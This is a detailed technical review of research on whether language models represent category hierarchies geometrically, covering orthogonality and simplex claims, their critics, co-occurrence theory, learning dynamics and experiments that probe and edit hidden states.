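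The similarity between mammal and bird also fits the exact theory less well than it seems to. As the previous section showed, the two would be almost orthogonal after whitening if every word had ideal values, so the similarity must come from words whose values are not ideal. The model's categories appear to overlap a little instead of having the sharp boundaries described in the theory.

### The pictures of animals

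The best-known scatter plots from this work, in which animal, mammal and bird words form neat clusters at the predicted places, don't use WordNet's categories. WordNet's subdivisions of "animal" include "chordate", "aquatic vertebrate" and "invertebrate", but Park and colleagues wanted familiar ones such as fish and insects. So they had ChatGPT-4 write lists of plants and of six groups of animals (mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects) and checked the lists by hand.

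This is a reasonable way to make an illustration, but it means that the tidiest evidence comes from categories the researchers arranged for that purpose. They also estimated the vectors from the same words they plotted. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that the mammal words helped determine both the animal axis and the mammal axis, so it would be surprising if they were not high on both. The reader adds that, judging by the code, the vertical axis is the mammal vector with its animal component removed. If so, the two axes are perpendicular by construction, whatever the model has learned.

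### Nonsense categories give similar pictures

Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and three colleagues published that critique in December 2024 for the blog track of ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. They ran Park and colleagues' code with the same settings on two new sets of words.

The first collection consists of emotion words in six groups, including joy and sadness. Golechha and his colleagues expected joy words to have negative values on the sadness vector, since the two are opposites. Instead, the joy words clustered around zero, much as the theory predicts for unrelated categories. The second collection has five nonsense categories of about a hundred words each, one of which begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories produced the same right angles as the animals and also formed simplices. The critics also replaced Gemma's trained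 unembedding vectors with random ones, and the animal categories still showed the same geometry.

The nonsense result is expected when the plotted words are the same ones used to estimate the direction. A hundred random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are, on average, about 4.5 standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary along the direction of their own average, so they look like a well-separated category although they have nothing in common. If the critics had held back 30 per cent of the words, those words should have landed near zero, as held-out words did in the shuffled control. The experiment therefore discredits the scatter plots, including those of animals, but not the test on held-out words.

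The nonsense words may not have been entirely random, because the critics got them from ChatGPT and most name concrete things. A reader of the group's earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed simplices, but closer to the centre than the animal categories, and the two-dimensional plot was less clear. This informal check suggests that the animal categories have some real structure beyond what any set of words would show.

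The result for joy and sadness is harder to interpret. A co-author of the original paper replied under the earlier post that the plot uses only the vectors for sadness and for all emotions. The plot therefore can't show whether the vectors for joy and sadness are orthogonal, opposite or neither.

It isn't obvious that the vectors for sadness and joy should be opposite. In a later email exchange, Park and colleagues argued that some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. For example, a sentence that begins "She was overcome with" calls for a strong emotion but doesn't determine which. The critics remained worried that if opposites are at right angles, you can't use one direction to steer both ways. Subtracting the sadness vector would indeed only make sadness words less likely, without favouring joy words over unrelated words such as "chair". But you can steer from sadness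 to joy by adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector, as Park and colleagues do for plant and animal.

### Does whitening make everything orthogonal?

The critics' theoretical argument is that whitening itself can produce the orthogonality. In their simplest case, the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, so whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever they were before. Hierarchical orthogonality then holds for any taxonomy, even a made-up one.

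Their example has six tokens, the letters a to f. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). After whitening, each letter can have its own axis, so a is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and b is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The concept vectors that satisfy the theory are then:

- blegg (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)
- lant (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
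- lant − blegg (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of the first and third vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the difference between lant and blegg is exactly perpendicular to blegg, even though the words are meaningless.

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so the condition fails by a factor of 125. Golechha and his colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the conclusion still holds approximately, because random vectors in such a large space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

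Whether the critics are right depends on which pairs of words you compare. Whitening gives the whole vocabulary a variance of 1 along the direction of any one token, say "dog", so a typical token has a value of about 1 along it. Since the tokens have a typical length of 45, their typical cosine with "dog" is about 1/45, or 0.02. This is true of any whitened vocabulary, trained or random, so the critics are correct that two arbitrary words will be nearly at right angles and that we learn nothing about the model from this.

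But whitening only fixes the variance over the whole vocabulary. In the critics' simple case, with just 2,048 tokens, "dog" would account for all the variance along its own direction, so every other token would have a cosine of zero with it. With 256,000 tokens, "dog" accounts for less than 1 per cent. Suppose 200 other animal words had a cosine of 0.3 with it, about 14 times the chance level. They would account for another 14 per cent, leaving about 85 per cent for the rest of the vocabulary. So whitening at Gemma's scale is compatible with strong similarities within categories, and the held-out test shows that such similarities exist.

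Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappear without whitening. Both sides would expect this result, so it doesn't help decide the dispute. Park and colleagues' theory predicts right angles only in the whitened space, and the critics think whitening creates them.

### Why nesting alone produces right angles

A more specific artefact comes from how the categories are nested. Park and colleagues work through an example in an appendix, where a child category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". These categories don't form a meaningful taxonomy, but the parent still contains every word in the child.

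Suppose the six word vectors are mutually orthogonal and equally long, as random vectors in a large space roughly are. The parent vector is the average of all six, so each word has the same dot product with it. Any average of these words has that same dot product with the parent, including the child vector, which averages three of them, and the parent itself. The dot product of child − parent with parent is therefore zero, which means they are orthogonal.

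This reasoning doesn't depend on what the words mean or how many there are. It works for a child category with 60 words and a parent category with 500, and it also applies to the lants and bleggs. It explains why the critics could reproduce hierarchical orthogonality with made-up categories and random vectors, and it is a better explanation than the general point that random directions are nearly perpendicular.

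The first control for orthogonality replaces the parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine between parent and child − parent is then far from zero, which follows from subtracting one unrelated vector from another. For example, if the child is (1, 0) and the random parent is (0, 1), child − parent is (1, −1), and its cosine with the parent is −0.71. The control shows that the right angles in the real taxonomy aren't a general property of large spaces. It doesn't show that they come from meaning, because the real parent contains the child's words and a random parent doesn't, so this overlap could also explain the difference.

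### Breaking the nesting

The other controls concern the nesting. When Park and colleagues used all the words, the shuffled vectors satisfied hierarchical orthogonality about as well as the real ones. So their main measurement alone was not evidence that the model had learned a taxonomy.

They then estimated each concept vector from an independent sample of 70 per cent of the category's words. This broke the nesting, because the sample for mammal now contained some words that were missing from the sample for animal. The cosine between the vectors for animal-type parents and the difference vectors (child − parent) stayed close to zero for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. They got a similar result for successive steps down the taxonomy, such as mammal − animal and carnivore − mammal, and for verbs and LLaMA-3.

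A cosine of −0.2 is about nine times the chance level in 2,048 dimensions, so the difference between the real and shuffled vectors is not noise. Arithmetic predicts roughly this value. If we use plain averages again, each word in the mammal sample has a 70 per cent chance of also being in the animal sample. If the vectors are random, the words in both samples have a value of about 1 on the animal vector and the other mammal words about 0. The mammal sample therefore averages 0.7 on the animal vector, but a right angle requires 1. The resulting cosine is −0.24 if the child category has half of the parent's words and −0.19 if it has a third.

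For real vectors, the held-out test found that words missing from the animal sample also have values near 1 on the animal vector. Mammals are as high on it as other animals, so the mammal sample also averages close to 1, and the right angle between animal and mammal − animal follows almost automatically. This agrees with the theory, which derives hierarchical orthogonality from equal values. But it also means that the experiment with 70 per cent samples is mainly the held-out test in another form, and we shouldn't count the two as independent confirmations.

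The calculation also shows why the critics' standard doesn't apply to this experiment. They count a result as interesting only if the remaining dot products are clearly closer to zero than those of random vectors, which is a demanding test when random vectors have a cosine of 0.02. With independent samples, however, random vectors have a cosine of −0.2, and the dot products of the real vectors have to be closer to zero than that.

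### Has either side answered the other?

The first version of Park and colleagues' paper won the best paper award at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Its abstract presented the claim that simple categories form simplices as a finding. The author who replied under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and said that the second version added a comprehensive set in response, including the random parents, the shuffled vectors and the independent samples.

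Golechha wrote in the same discussion that Park and colleagues had shared updated results with much better shuffling controls. But the longer critique doesn't discuss the shuffled vectors or the 70 per cent samples. Its section on orthogonality refers to the scatter plots and the grid of cosines, and in their ICLR poster the critics still say that similar results from random data undermine the original conclusions. The revised paper, which Park and colleagues presented as a talk at the same conference in April 2025, contains the controls but doesn't cite the critique. So Park and colleagues have answered the objection about orthogonality with data, and the critics have not published a reply.

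On simplices, Park and colleagues conceded more. In the published abstract, they describe polytopes as a straightforward way to represent categories such as mammal, bird and fish. In the reply, the author describes the contribution as giving concept vectors a definite length, which then leads to polytopes. The critics' experiments don't contradict this point about definitions. But random categories form simplices too, so the claim about simplices fails as an empirical discovery about language models.

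### Is it a hierarchy or just a set of clusters?

In the held-out test, Gemma's unembedding vectors share a component within most of the WordNet categories tested, and neither whitening nor the number of dimensions can explain this. Hierarchical orthogonality holds for real categories after Park and colleagues remove the effect of nesting. This is a weaker result, because the orthogonality follows from the shared components and doesn't require the model to have arranged them as a tree.

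An artificial category of birds and tools, in about equal numbers, would pass both the held-out test and the perpendicularity test, even though the two groups have nothing in common. Birds resemble each other and tools resemble each other, so the average of all these words would point halfway between the two groups. New bird words and new tool words would both have values of about 1 on this average. The bird vector minus the average would be perpendicular to the average, even with independent samples. Neither side reports testing such a category. Shuffling removes all meaning at once, so it can't distinguish a model that has learned that birds and mammals belong together from one that has only learned what birds are and what mammals are.

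We can make this distinction by measuring the similarity between siblings. The vectors for bird and tool would be nearly orthogonal, whereas those for mammal and bird are visibly similar in Gemma, as are those for many other siblings in WordNet. Random vectors don't reproduce this similarity, which is the best evidence in the paper that the model represents the broader categories. A useful follow-up would report the size of the effect and compare natural parent categories with artificial ones made from equally coherent children.

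## Why would such a structure arise from text?

A language model learns to predict text, a task that doesn't specify a taxonomy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that it doesn't need to, because the taxonomy is already reflected in which words appear near each other.

### Related words appear near each other

Nava and Wyart took the English Wikipedia, removed every word that isn't a noun in WordNet, and counted how often each pair of nouns appeared within 16 places of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Frequent words appear near everything, so they compared each count with chance. If R is the observed frequency of a pair divided by the frequency expected from two unrelated words, the pair's score is

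M = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1).

The score is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and approaches 2 when they appear together far more often. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the number of links d between the two words in WordNet. The fitted curve is 1.967 × exp(−1.235d), so each extra link divides the score by about 3.4. The last column of the table converts the fitted scores back into R.

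| Links apart | Example | Score | Frequency relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.967 | 120 |
| 1 | bird and animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird and plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird and flower | 0.014 | 1.01 |

The signal is weak beyond parents and siblings. It is also an average, and individual pairs can deviate widely from it. "Bee" and "flower" are distant in WordNet, but people surely mention them together more often than "bee" and "oak". The theory treats such deviations as noise.

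### From counts to vectors

Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a single vector, learned from which words appear near each other. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that this training amounts to factorizing a table of co-occurrence scores, which means finding vectors whose dot products reproduce the table as closely as possible. Nava and Wyart use a version of this result in which the table contains the scores M.

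The best vectors come from the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. A word's coordinate for each pattern is its number in that pattern times the square root of the eigenvalue, so the patterns with the largest eigenvalues contribute most to the geometry.

Take four words, with flower and tree under "plant" and bird and fish under "animal". Siblings are two links apart and cousins four, so the fitted curve gives this table:

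| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

One of its eigenvectors gives −1 to both plants and 1 to both animals. Multiplying the row for "flower" by this pattern gives −1.967 − 0.166 + 0.014 + 0.014 = −2.105, which is 2.105 times the −1 we started with. The other rows work the same way. The full list is:

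| Pattern | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.16 |
| plants against animals | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2.11 |
| flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.80 |

The split between plants and animals has a larger eigenvalue than the two finer splits because it puts siblings, such as "bird" and "fish", on the same side. Siblings have a positive score with each other, which raises the eigenvalue when they are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides, as they are in the finer splits.

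This example leaves out the inner nodes, "plant", "animal" and "organism", which are also words with vectors. Including them keeps the eigenvalues in the same order but widens the gaps between them. The eigenvalues are then about 3.47 for the pattern in which all seven words have the same sign, 2.71 for plants against animals and 1.80 for each of the finer splits, followed by three smaller ones. "Animal" is only one link from both "bird" and "fish", so adding it makes its side of the tree more closely connected.

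Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any regular tree, in which all branches at a given level divide in the same way, as long as the scores are positive and fall with distance. If a pattern contrasts one half of a branch with the other, any word outside the branch is equally far from both halves, so their contributions cancel and the pattern stays confined to the branch. The leading eigenvalue for a taller branch is at least as large as that for a shorter one, so broad splits come before fine ones.

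### Does the pattern appear in real vectors?

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart computed word2vec-style vectors directly from the Wikipedia table, with 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma-2B. They also took Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors. They sampled 15-word trees from a cleaned version of WordNet with 11,735 words. Each tree starts with one word and has three levels below it, with two children for every word above the bottom level. They compared the leading eigenvectors of each tree's actual dot products with those predicted by the fitted curve.

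The comparison measures how much the space spanned by the first k actual eigenvectors overlaps with the space spanned by the first k predicted ones. The overlap is 1 if the two spaces are identical and k/15 on average if one of them is random. Comparing the eigenvectors one by one wouldn't work, because flower against tree and bird against fish have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is an equally good eigenvector.

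The test used up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 root words, including "organism" and "cognition". Both sets of vectors matched the predictions substantially better than shuffled vectors did. They also did better than a stricter control, which keeps the same 15 vectors but shuffles their positions in the tree. The words in a tree about organisms probably resemble one another in many ways, and this control keeps those resemblances and changes only the arrangement. Using smaller trees of seven words made it possible to test 144 roots, and most of those also beat the stricter control.

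This helps answer whether Gemma has a tree or only separate clusters, which Park and colleagues' controls left open. A split between plants and animals can come first in the spectrum only if words in different sub-branches of the same side resemble each other. However, the score for each root sums the overlap over all values of k, so it doesn't separate the contribution of the broad splits from that of the fine ones.

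The match with the predicted tree remained well above both controls when the vectors were centred but not whitened, so whitening can't be responsible for it. This makes it a more robust finding than Park and colleagues' right angles, which don't hold without whitening.

### Do the right angles need another explanation?

Nava and Wyart next asked whether co-occurrence could also account for hierarchical orthogonality. They generated vectors without a language model, using only the fitted curve and the WordNet distances, and applied Park and colleagues' test with independent samples to them. As with Gemma, the cosines between parent and child − parent were concentrated near zero, but they were not when the parents were chosen randomly or the vectors were shuffled.

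The cosines weren't exactly zero, even though these vectors contain no noise, partly because real branches are uneven in size. Suppose "animal" contained one bird and two fish, with scores from the same curve. The average of all three would lean toward the fish because there are more of them, and the angle between animal and fish − animal would be about 88 degrees. The co-occurrence account predicts small departures from 90 degrees like this one, whereas under Park and colleagues' theory any departure must be an imperfection in the model.

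The geometry is real, but it is not necessarily a mechanism for handling hierarchy. Vectors fitted to word counts end up in nearly the arrangement that Park and colleagues derived from the requirements of steering, although nobody designed them to. Nava and Wyart conclude that such organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Even so, a direction that separates animals from plants steers equally well whatever its origin, and a model could have learned to use it.

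The evidence shows that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce this structure, but not that it is the actual cause in Gemma. The vectors in the orthogonality test also came from a smooth curve applied to WordNet distances, so they already had the tree built in. Running the same test on vectors computed from the irregular Wikipedia counts would be more direct.

The theory also doesn't cover how a model uses context to choose between the senses of an ambiguous word like "bat". Each word in the analysis stands for only one synset. Nava and Wyart don't derive what a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns during training. They report a much weaker match in hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. They measure the co-occurrence of related words but don't explain it. If they are right, the position of a word like "human" depends on the words people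 write near it, and may differ from its place in WordNet.

### Why broad distinctions come first

The eigenvalues describe finished vectors, not the order in which a network learns. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) worked out whether a very simple kind of network, a deep linear network, also learns broad distinctions before finer ones. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as being able to fly. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so the equations for its learning can be solved exactly.

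A small variant of their example has four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. All of them grow, only the animals move, only the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The table breaks down into patterns much like the ones above. The strengths of these patterns are called singular values because the table's rows and columns are different things, items and properties. They are √7 for what all items share, √3 for animals against plants, and 1 for each of the finer distinctions.

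With s for the singular value of a pattern, a for how much of it the network has learned and τ for a constant that depends on the learning rate, the two-layer network follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a) / τ.

Each layer's correction is multiplied by the other layer's weights, so a pattern grows in proportion to its current strength. It starts near zero, barely changes for a long time, and then grows quickly. The wait is roughly proportional to 1/s. In the example, the finer distinctions take about 1.7 times as long to learn as the one between animals and plants. A network with only one layer of weights follows da/dt = (s − a)/τ instead and learns all the patterns at about the same time. The order of learning therefore depends on the network's depth as well as on the data.

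A network that learns broad distinctions first should make temporary errors about individual items. Once it has learned what all items share, it gives "can fly" a value of 0.25 for every item, because one in four items can fly. After it has learned to separate animals from plants, the value for salmon rises to 0.5, the same as for canary. It falls to 0 only when the network distinguishes birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children's belief that worms have bones, which they can't have learned from experience.

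The theory also makes membership a matter of degree, whereas Park and colleagues' theory gives all birds the same value. An item's value in the bird–fish pattern measures how typical a bird or fish it is. The theory also gives a threshold for which categories a network learns. In an environment of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a network can learn a category of only 40 items that tend to share 40 properties. Dogs share many properties, but things that are red and can't swim share few others, so a network is less likely to group them.

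Language models learn from text rather than lists of properties, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) connect the two cases in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. They represent the training text as a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, which records whether the word ever follows that context. They argue that a model trained to predict the next word implicitly factorizes a centred version of this table. They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, the model learns the table's patterns in order of their singular values.

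Researchers trained a small transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that lives in water is", each completed with a suitable plant or animal. The model had learned the broad classes of animals and plants by its 20th pass through the data. It learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

The mathematics behind this order requires a squared-error loss, which language models don't normally use. The analysis of the finished vectors assumes at least as many dimensions as words, and Gemma-2B has far fewer. Ordinary text also contains much more than taxonomy. In samples from children's stories and Wikipedia, single patterns were hard to interpret, and combinations of the leading ones mostly picked out grammatical groups such as past-tense verbs. The difference between plants and animals comes first when the data cover only plants and animals,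 but in real text grammatical differences may come before it.

### What happens when real models train?

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracks the unembedding vectors of Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. A linear probe could first read broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from these vectors between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training. This is very early, as the theory suggests, but the study tested only 35 broad categories, so it doesn't show when finer ones appear.

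Verbs provide better evidence for the order itself. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) compared the words GPT-2 predicts after verbs of giving ("gave it to the") and verbs of motion ("went to the"). Predictions for the two classes began to differ about 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within a class did. For two other classes, both changes began at the same time. When they tracked plain co-occurrence counts over a growing amount of text, individual verbs diverged before the classes did. The order therefore comes from how the network learns from the counts, not from the counts alone, which fits Saxe and colleagues' result that depth matters.

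*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer on an invented grammar with nested word categories. The model separated the categories at the middle level by step 69,000 and those at the lowest level by step 134,000. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) found evidence for the opposite order using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many separate features. The sampled features suggested that the model learned about particular tokens first and abstract concepts later. The findings may be compatible, since a model could separate two classes of words early without having a distinct feature for either. But "broad before fine" isn't yet an established rule for language models.

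All of these studies observe structure that was already in the text, whereas Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) added their own in *Latent Taxonomies*. They invented eight entities with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", arranged them in a binary tree, and gave each branch its own made-up properties. They then wrote sentences that stated only which entity had which property and never named a category. They mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2, another family of open models, where the sentences accounted for about 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens.

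After training, but not before, a clustering algorithm recovered the entire tree from the hidden states of OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from those of Pythia-160M. The models also generalized along the tree. After learning a new property of one entity, they assigned it a higher probability for that entity's sibling than they assigned to properties of more distant entities. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text. This is the most direct evidence that patterns in text are enough to create a taxonomy inside a language model, although a tree of eight invented names is far tidier than anything in Wikipedia.

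The effect on generalization was weaker in larger models. An account based only on word statistics wouldn't predict this, because all the models were trained on the same sentences. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that large models can memorize each fact quickly and so have less need for categories, and the larger Pythia models did memorize faster.

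## Is the hierarchy present inside the network, and does it affect what the model says?

Most of the results so far concern unembedding vectors, which a model uses only in its last step. They don't show whether the earlier layers, where the model computes its answer, also represent the taxonomy. Each unembedding vector also stands for a single token, so "killer whale" and "Babe Ruth" have no vector of their own. Hidden states can represent such names, because by the last token of a name the model can combine information from all its tokens. But hidden states also contain information about grammar, topic and much else, which makes a taxonomy harder to find.

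### Looking for a tree in the hidden states

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a structural probe. This is a linear map, which they fit so that distances between words after the mapping match distances in WordNet. With h for a word's hidden state, d for the number of links between two words and B for the map, they minimize

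Σ | |(hᵢ − hⱼ)B|² − dᵢⱼ |, where the sum runs over pairs of words.

Squaring the distance makes sense if every link in the taxonomy is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The path from "dog" to "robin" has four links, going up through "mammal" to "animal" and down through "bird". The difference between the two vectors then consists of four perpendicular steps, so by the Pythagorean theorem its squared length is 4.

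Orhan and his colleagues fitted a 200-dimensional probe to WordNet's nouns, using 35,352 synsets, and tested it on held-out words. The rank correlation between the predicted and true distances was at most 0.29 in Pythia 1.4B and 0.41 in Llama 2 13B. The correlation was highest in the middle layers of both models, so the structure isn't simply present in the initial token vectors.

These correlations are modest compared with the 0.82 that the same method reached for the grammatical structure of sentences in Llama 2 13B. The structure of WordNet may partly explain the difference, because most pairs of nouns are many links apart, and in Nava and Wyart's curve such distances have almost no effect on co-occurrence. A model could therefore represent nearby branches well and still get a low score overall. Even a two-dimensional probe placed the largest groups of mammals sensibly in Pythia 1.4B.

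Shared words could instead raise the scores, since "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and also have a word in common. Speech models, which can detect this overlap in the audio, scored about 0.1, and those trained on music or environmental sounds did about as well as those trained on English. Some of the text models' score could also come from this kind of surface overlap, though probably not most of it.

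Nava and Wyart found only a weak match with the tree in middle layers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the probe result, because the probe can ignore most of what a hidden state contains. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) similarly assumes that a few dominant directions obscure the semantic structure of raw hidden states, so it compares them with versions that have the directions of greatest variance removed.

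### From a child to its parent

A structural probe only reads hidden states, so it can't show whether the hierarchy affects the model's output. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* by editing hidden states in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Qwen is a family of open models from Alibaba, and the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

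They used five taxonomies, or domains: locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. In the tree of persons, Babe Ruth comes under baseball player, which comes under athlete. For the tree of organisms, they reused Park and colleagues' words but arranged them by biological classification. It has 461 organisms at the bottom, 87 groups such as Carnivora above them, and six groups such as mammals at the top.

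Sakata and his colleagues first asked each model to pick the parent of each item from a list of options, and kept only the items it got right. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 389 of the 461 organisms and 48 of the 87 intermediate groups. The results therefore describe only how a model represents the parts of the taxonomy it can identify correctly.

Between an early layer and a later one, the network computes information about the parent from information about the child. The computation is nonlinear, but close to any particular input a linear map approximates it:

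parent ≈ W · child + b.

Here "child" is the hidden state at the last token of the child's name, "parent" is the average hidden state over the tokens of the parent's name, and W describes how small changes in the child affect the parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the child comes from layer 12 and the parent from layer 21. Sakata and his colleagues calculated W from the model itself for eight examples and averaged the results. They did this separately for each domain and each level, so the step from panther to Carnivora has a different W from the step from Carnivora to mammal.

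They then ran the map backwards. Subtracting b from the parent's hidden state and applying the inverse of W gives a direction that children of that parent should share. The average of these directions over examples, scaled to length 1, is the parent's concept vector. The backward map uses only a parent's hidden state, so it can also produce vectors for parents that were not in the training data. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

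Inverting W completely would amplify noise. If W doubles one direction and shrinks another to a hundredth, the inverse halves the first and multiplies the second by 100, including any error in it. So Sakata and his colleagues kept only the directions that W transmits most strongly. The hidden states have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions, but scores peaked when they kept about 150 to 250 directions. They conclude that the hierarchy occupies a relatively small subspace. That is plausible, but scores may also fall beyond the peak because the extra directions add noise, so I would not treat 150 to 250 as the number of dimensions the model uses.

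### Reading the parent and changing it

Sakata and his colleagues report two scores. One is accuracy, which measures whether the parent category can be read from the child's hidden state. They take the dot product of that hidden state with each candidate parent's concept vector, choose the candidate with the highest result, and count how often it is the right one.

Causality measures whether editing changes the answer. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtract the vector for France from the hidden state of "Paris" and add the one for Germany. In general, with β for the strength of the edit,

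h becomes h + β |h| (v(new parent) − v(old parent)).

They make this edit at every layer, on the last token of the child's name. It succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

The table compares the learned map with two simpler methods in Llama 3.1 8B. "Averaging" uses the mean of the children's hidden states as the concept vector. "SVM" is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. Because it can't predict categories it hasn't seen, its training data included part of the test set, which gave it an advantage.

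| Domain | Accuracy: averaging | Accuracy: SVM | Accuracy: learned map | Causality: averaging | Causality: SVM | Causality: learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
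| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

In all five domains, the learned map has the highest accuracy and causality, and its lead is often larger for causality. For organizations, the SVM identifies the parent correctly in 72 per cent of cases, but editing along its vectors changes the answer in only 35 per cent. A direction can separate categories well even if it has little effect on later layers.

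The exact values call for some caution. Sakata and his colleagues chose the layers and the number of directions that gave the best average of the two scores, and they do not mention using separate data to make that choice. Each value also averages over levels where the chance of guessing correctly differs. The top level of the organism tree has at most six candidates, while the level below has dozens.

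The causality test is also weaker than Park and colleagues' definition of a concept vector, which requires an edit to leave independent properties unchanged. An edit can pass this test even if it disrupts everything else, or if some third category ends up more likely than both parents. The test also scores only the model's predictions of the parent's name. It doesn't check whether moving "panther" from mammals to birds would also make the model predict that a panther lays eggs, which would be better evidence that the model uses the category to infer other properties.

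Some edits may fail because they change only the last token of a name. In Llama 3.1 8B, an edit meant to turn LeBron James from a basketball player into a tennis player didn't work. The edit left "LeBron" unchanged, and later tokens can still draw on it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the edit that turned Hank Aaron from a baseball player into a soccer player worked even though it left "Hank" unchanged.

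The method correctly placed the dolphin under Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but then placed it under fish instead of mammals. Llama 3.1 8B had passed the multiple-choice filter on these facts, so the error probably comes from the linear reading rather than from missing information in the model. The method uses a separate map for each level, so successive levels can disagree.

### A different subspace for each domain

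Sakata and his colleagues trained maps on one domain, such as athletes, and tested them on another, such as mammals. Accuracy remained fairly high for many combinations, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. The maps for different domains also respond to different subspaces of the hidden state. So models seem to have no single direction for "is a kind of" that works across domains, which matters for a word like "human" that belongs with both organisms and persons.

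The accuracy may last partly because the hidden states for "dolphin" and "mammal" are already similar before any mapping. If so, even a poor map would often pick the right parent. The baselines don't include a direct comparison of the two hidden states, which would show how much this similarity contributes.

Although the subspaces differ, Sakata and his colleagues report that the arrangement inside them is similar. In pictures of the concept vectors, categories from the same branch cluster together, and within a branch the main differences reflect depth in the hierarchy. To compare the shapes numerically, they used persistent homology, which places a growing ball around each point. As the balls meet, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and then fill in. The method records the radii at which this happens, so two sets of points can have similar records even if no point in one corresponds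 to a point in the other.

The average distance between the records of two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and an ordinary collection of nouns from sources such as film reviews and programming questions. But the points for the domains and the ordinary nouns were processed differently. The domain points are concept vectors, which are averages that have passed through the inverted map and have length 1, while the ordinary noun points are hidden states taken directly from the model. This difference could explain some of the gap. A better control would assign children to parents at random and then process them in the same way as the real domains.

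### How much depends on the prompt?

Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, had the weakest causality for organisms. Sakata and his colleagues suggest that the representations behind its predictions may not be linear. The main experiments used a multiple-choice format, in which the prompt lists the possible parents. In the appendix, they switched to plain sentences of the form "X is a" and causality rose in every model, which makes the nonlinear explanation less convincing.

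| Model | Multiple choice: learned map | Multiple choice: averaging | Plain sentence: learned map | Plain sentence: averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

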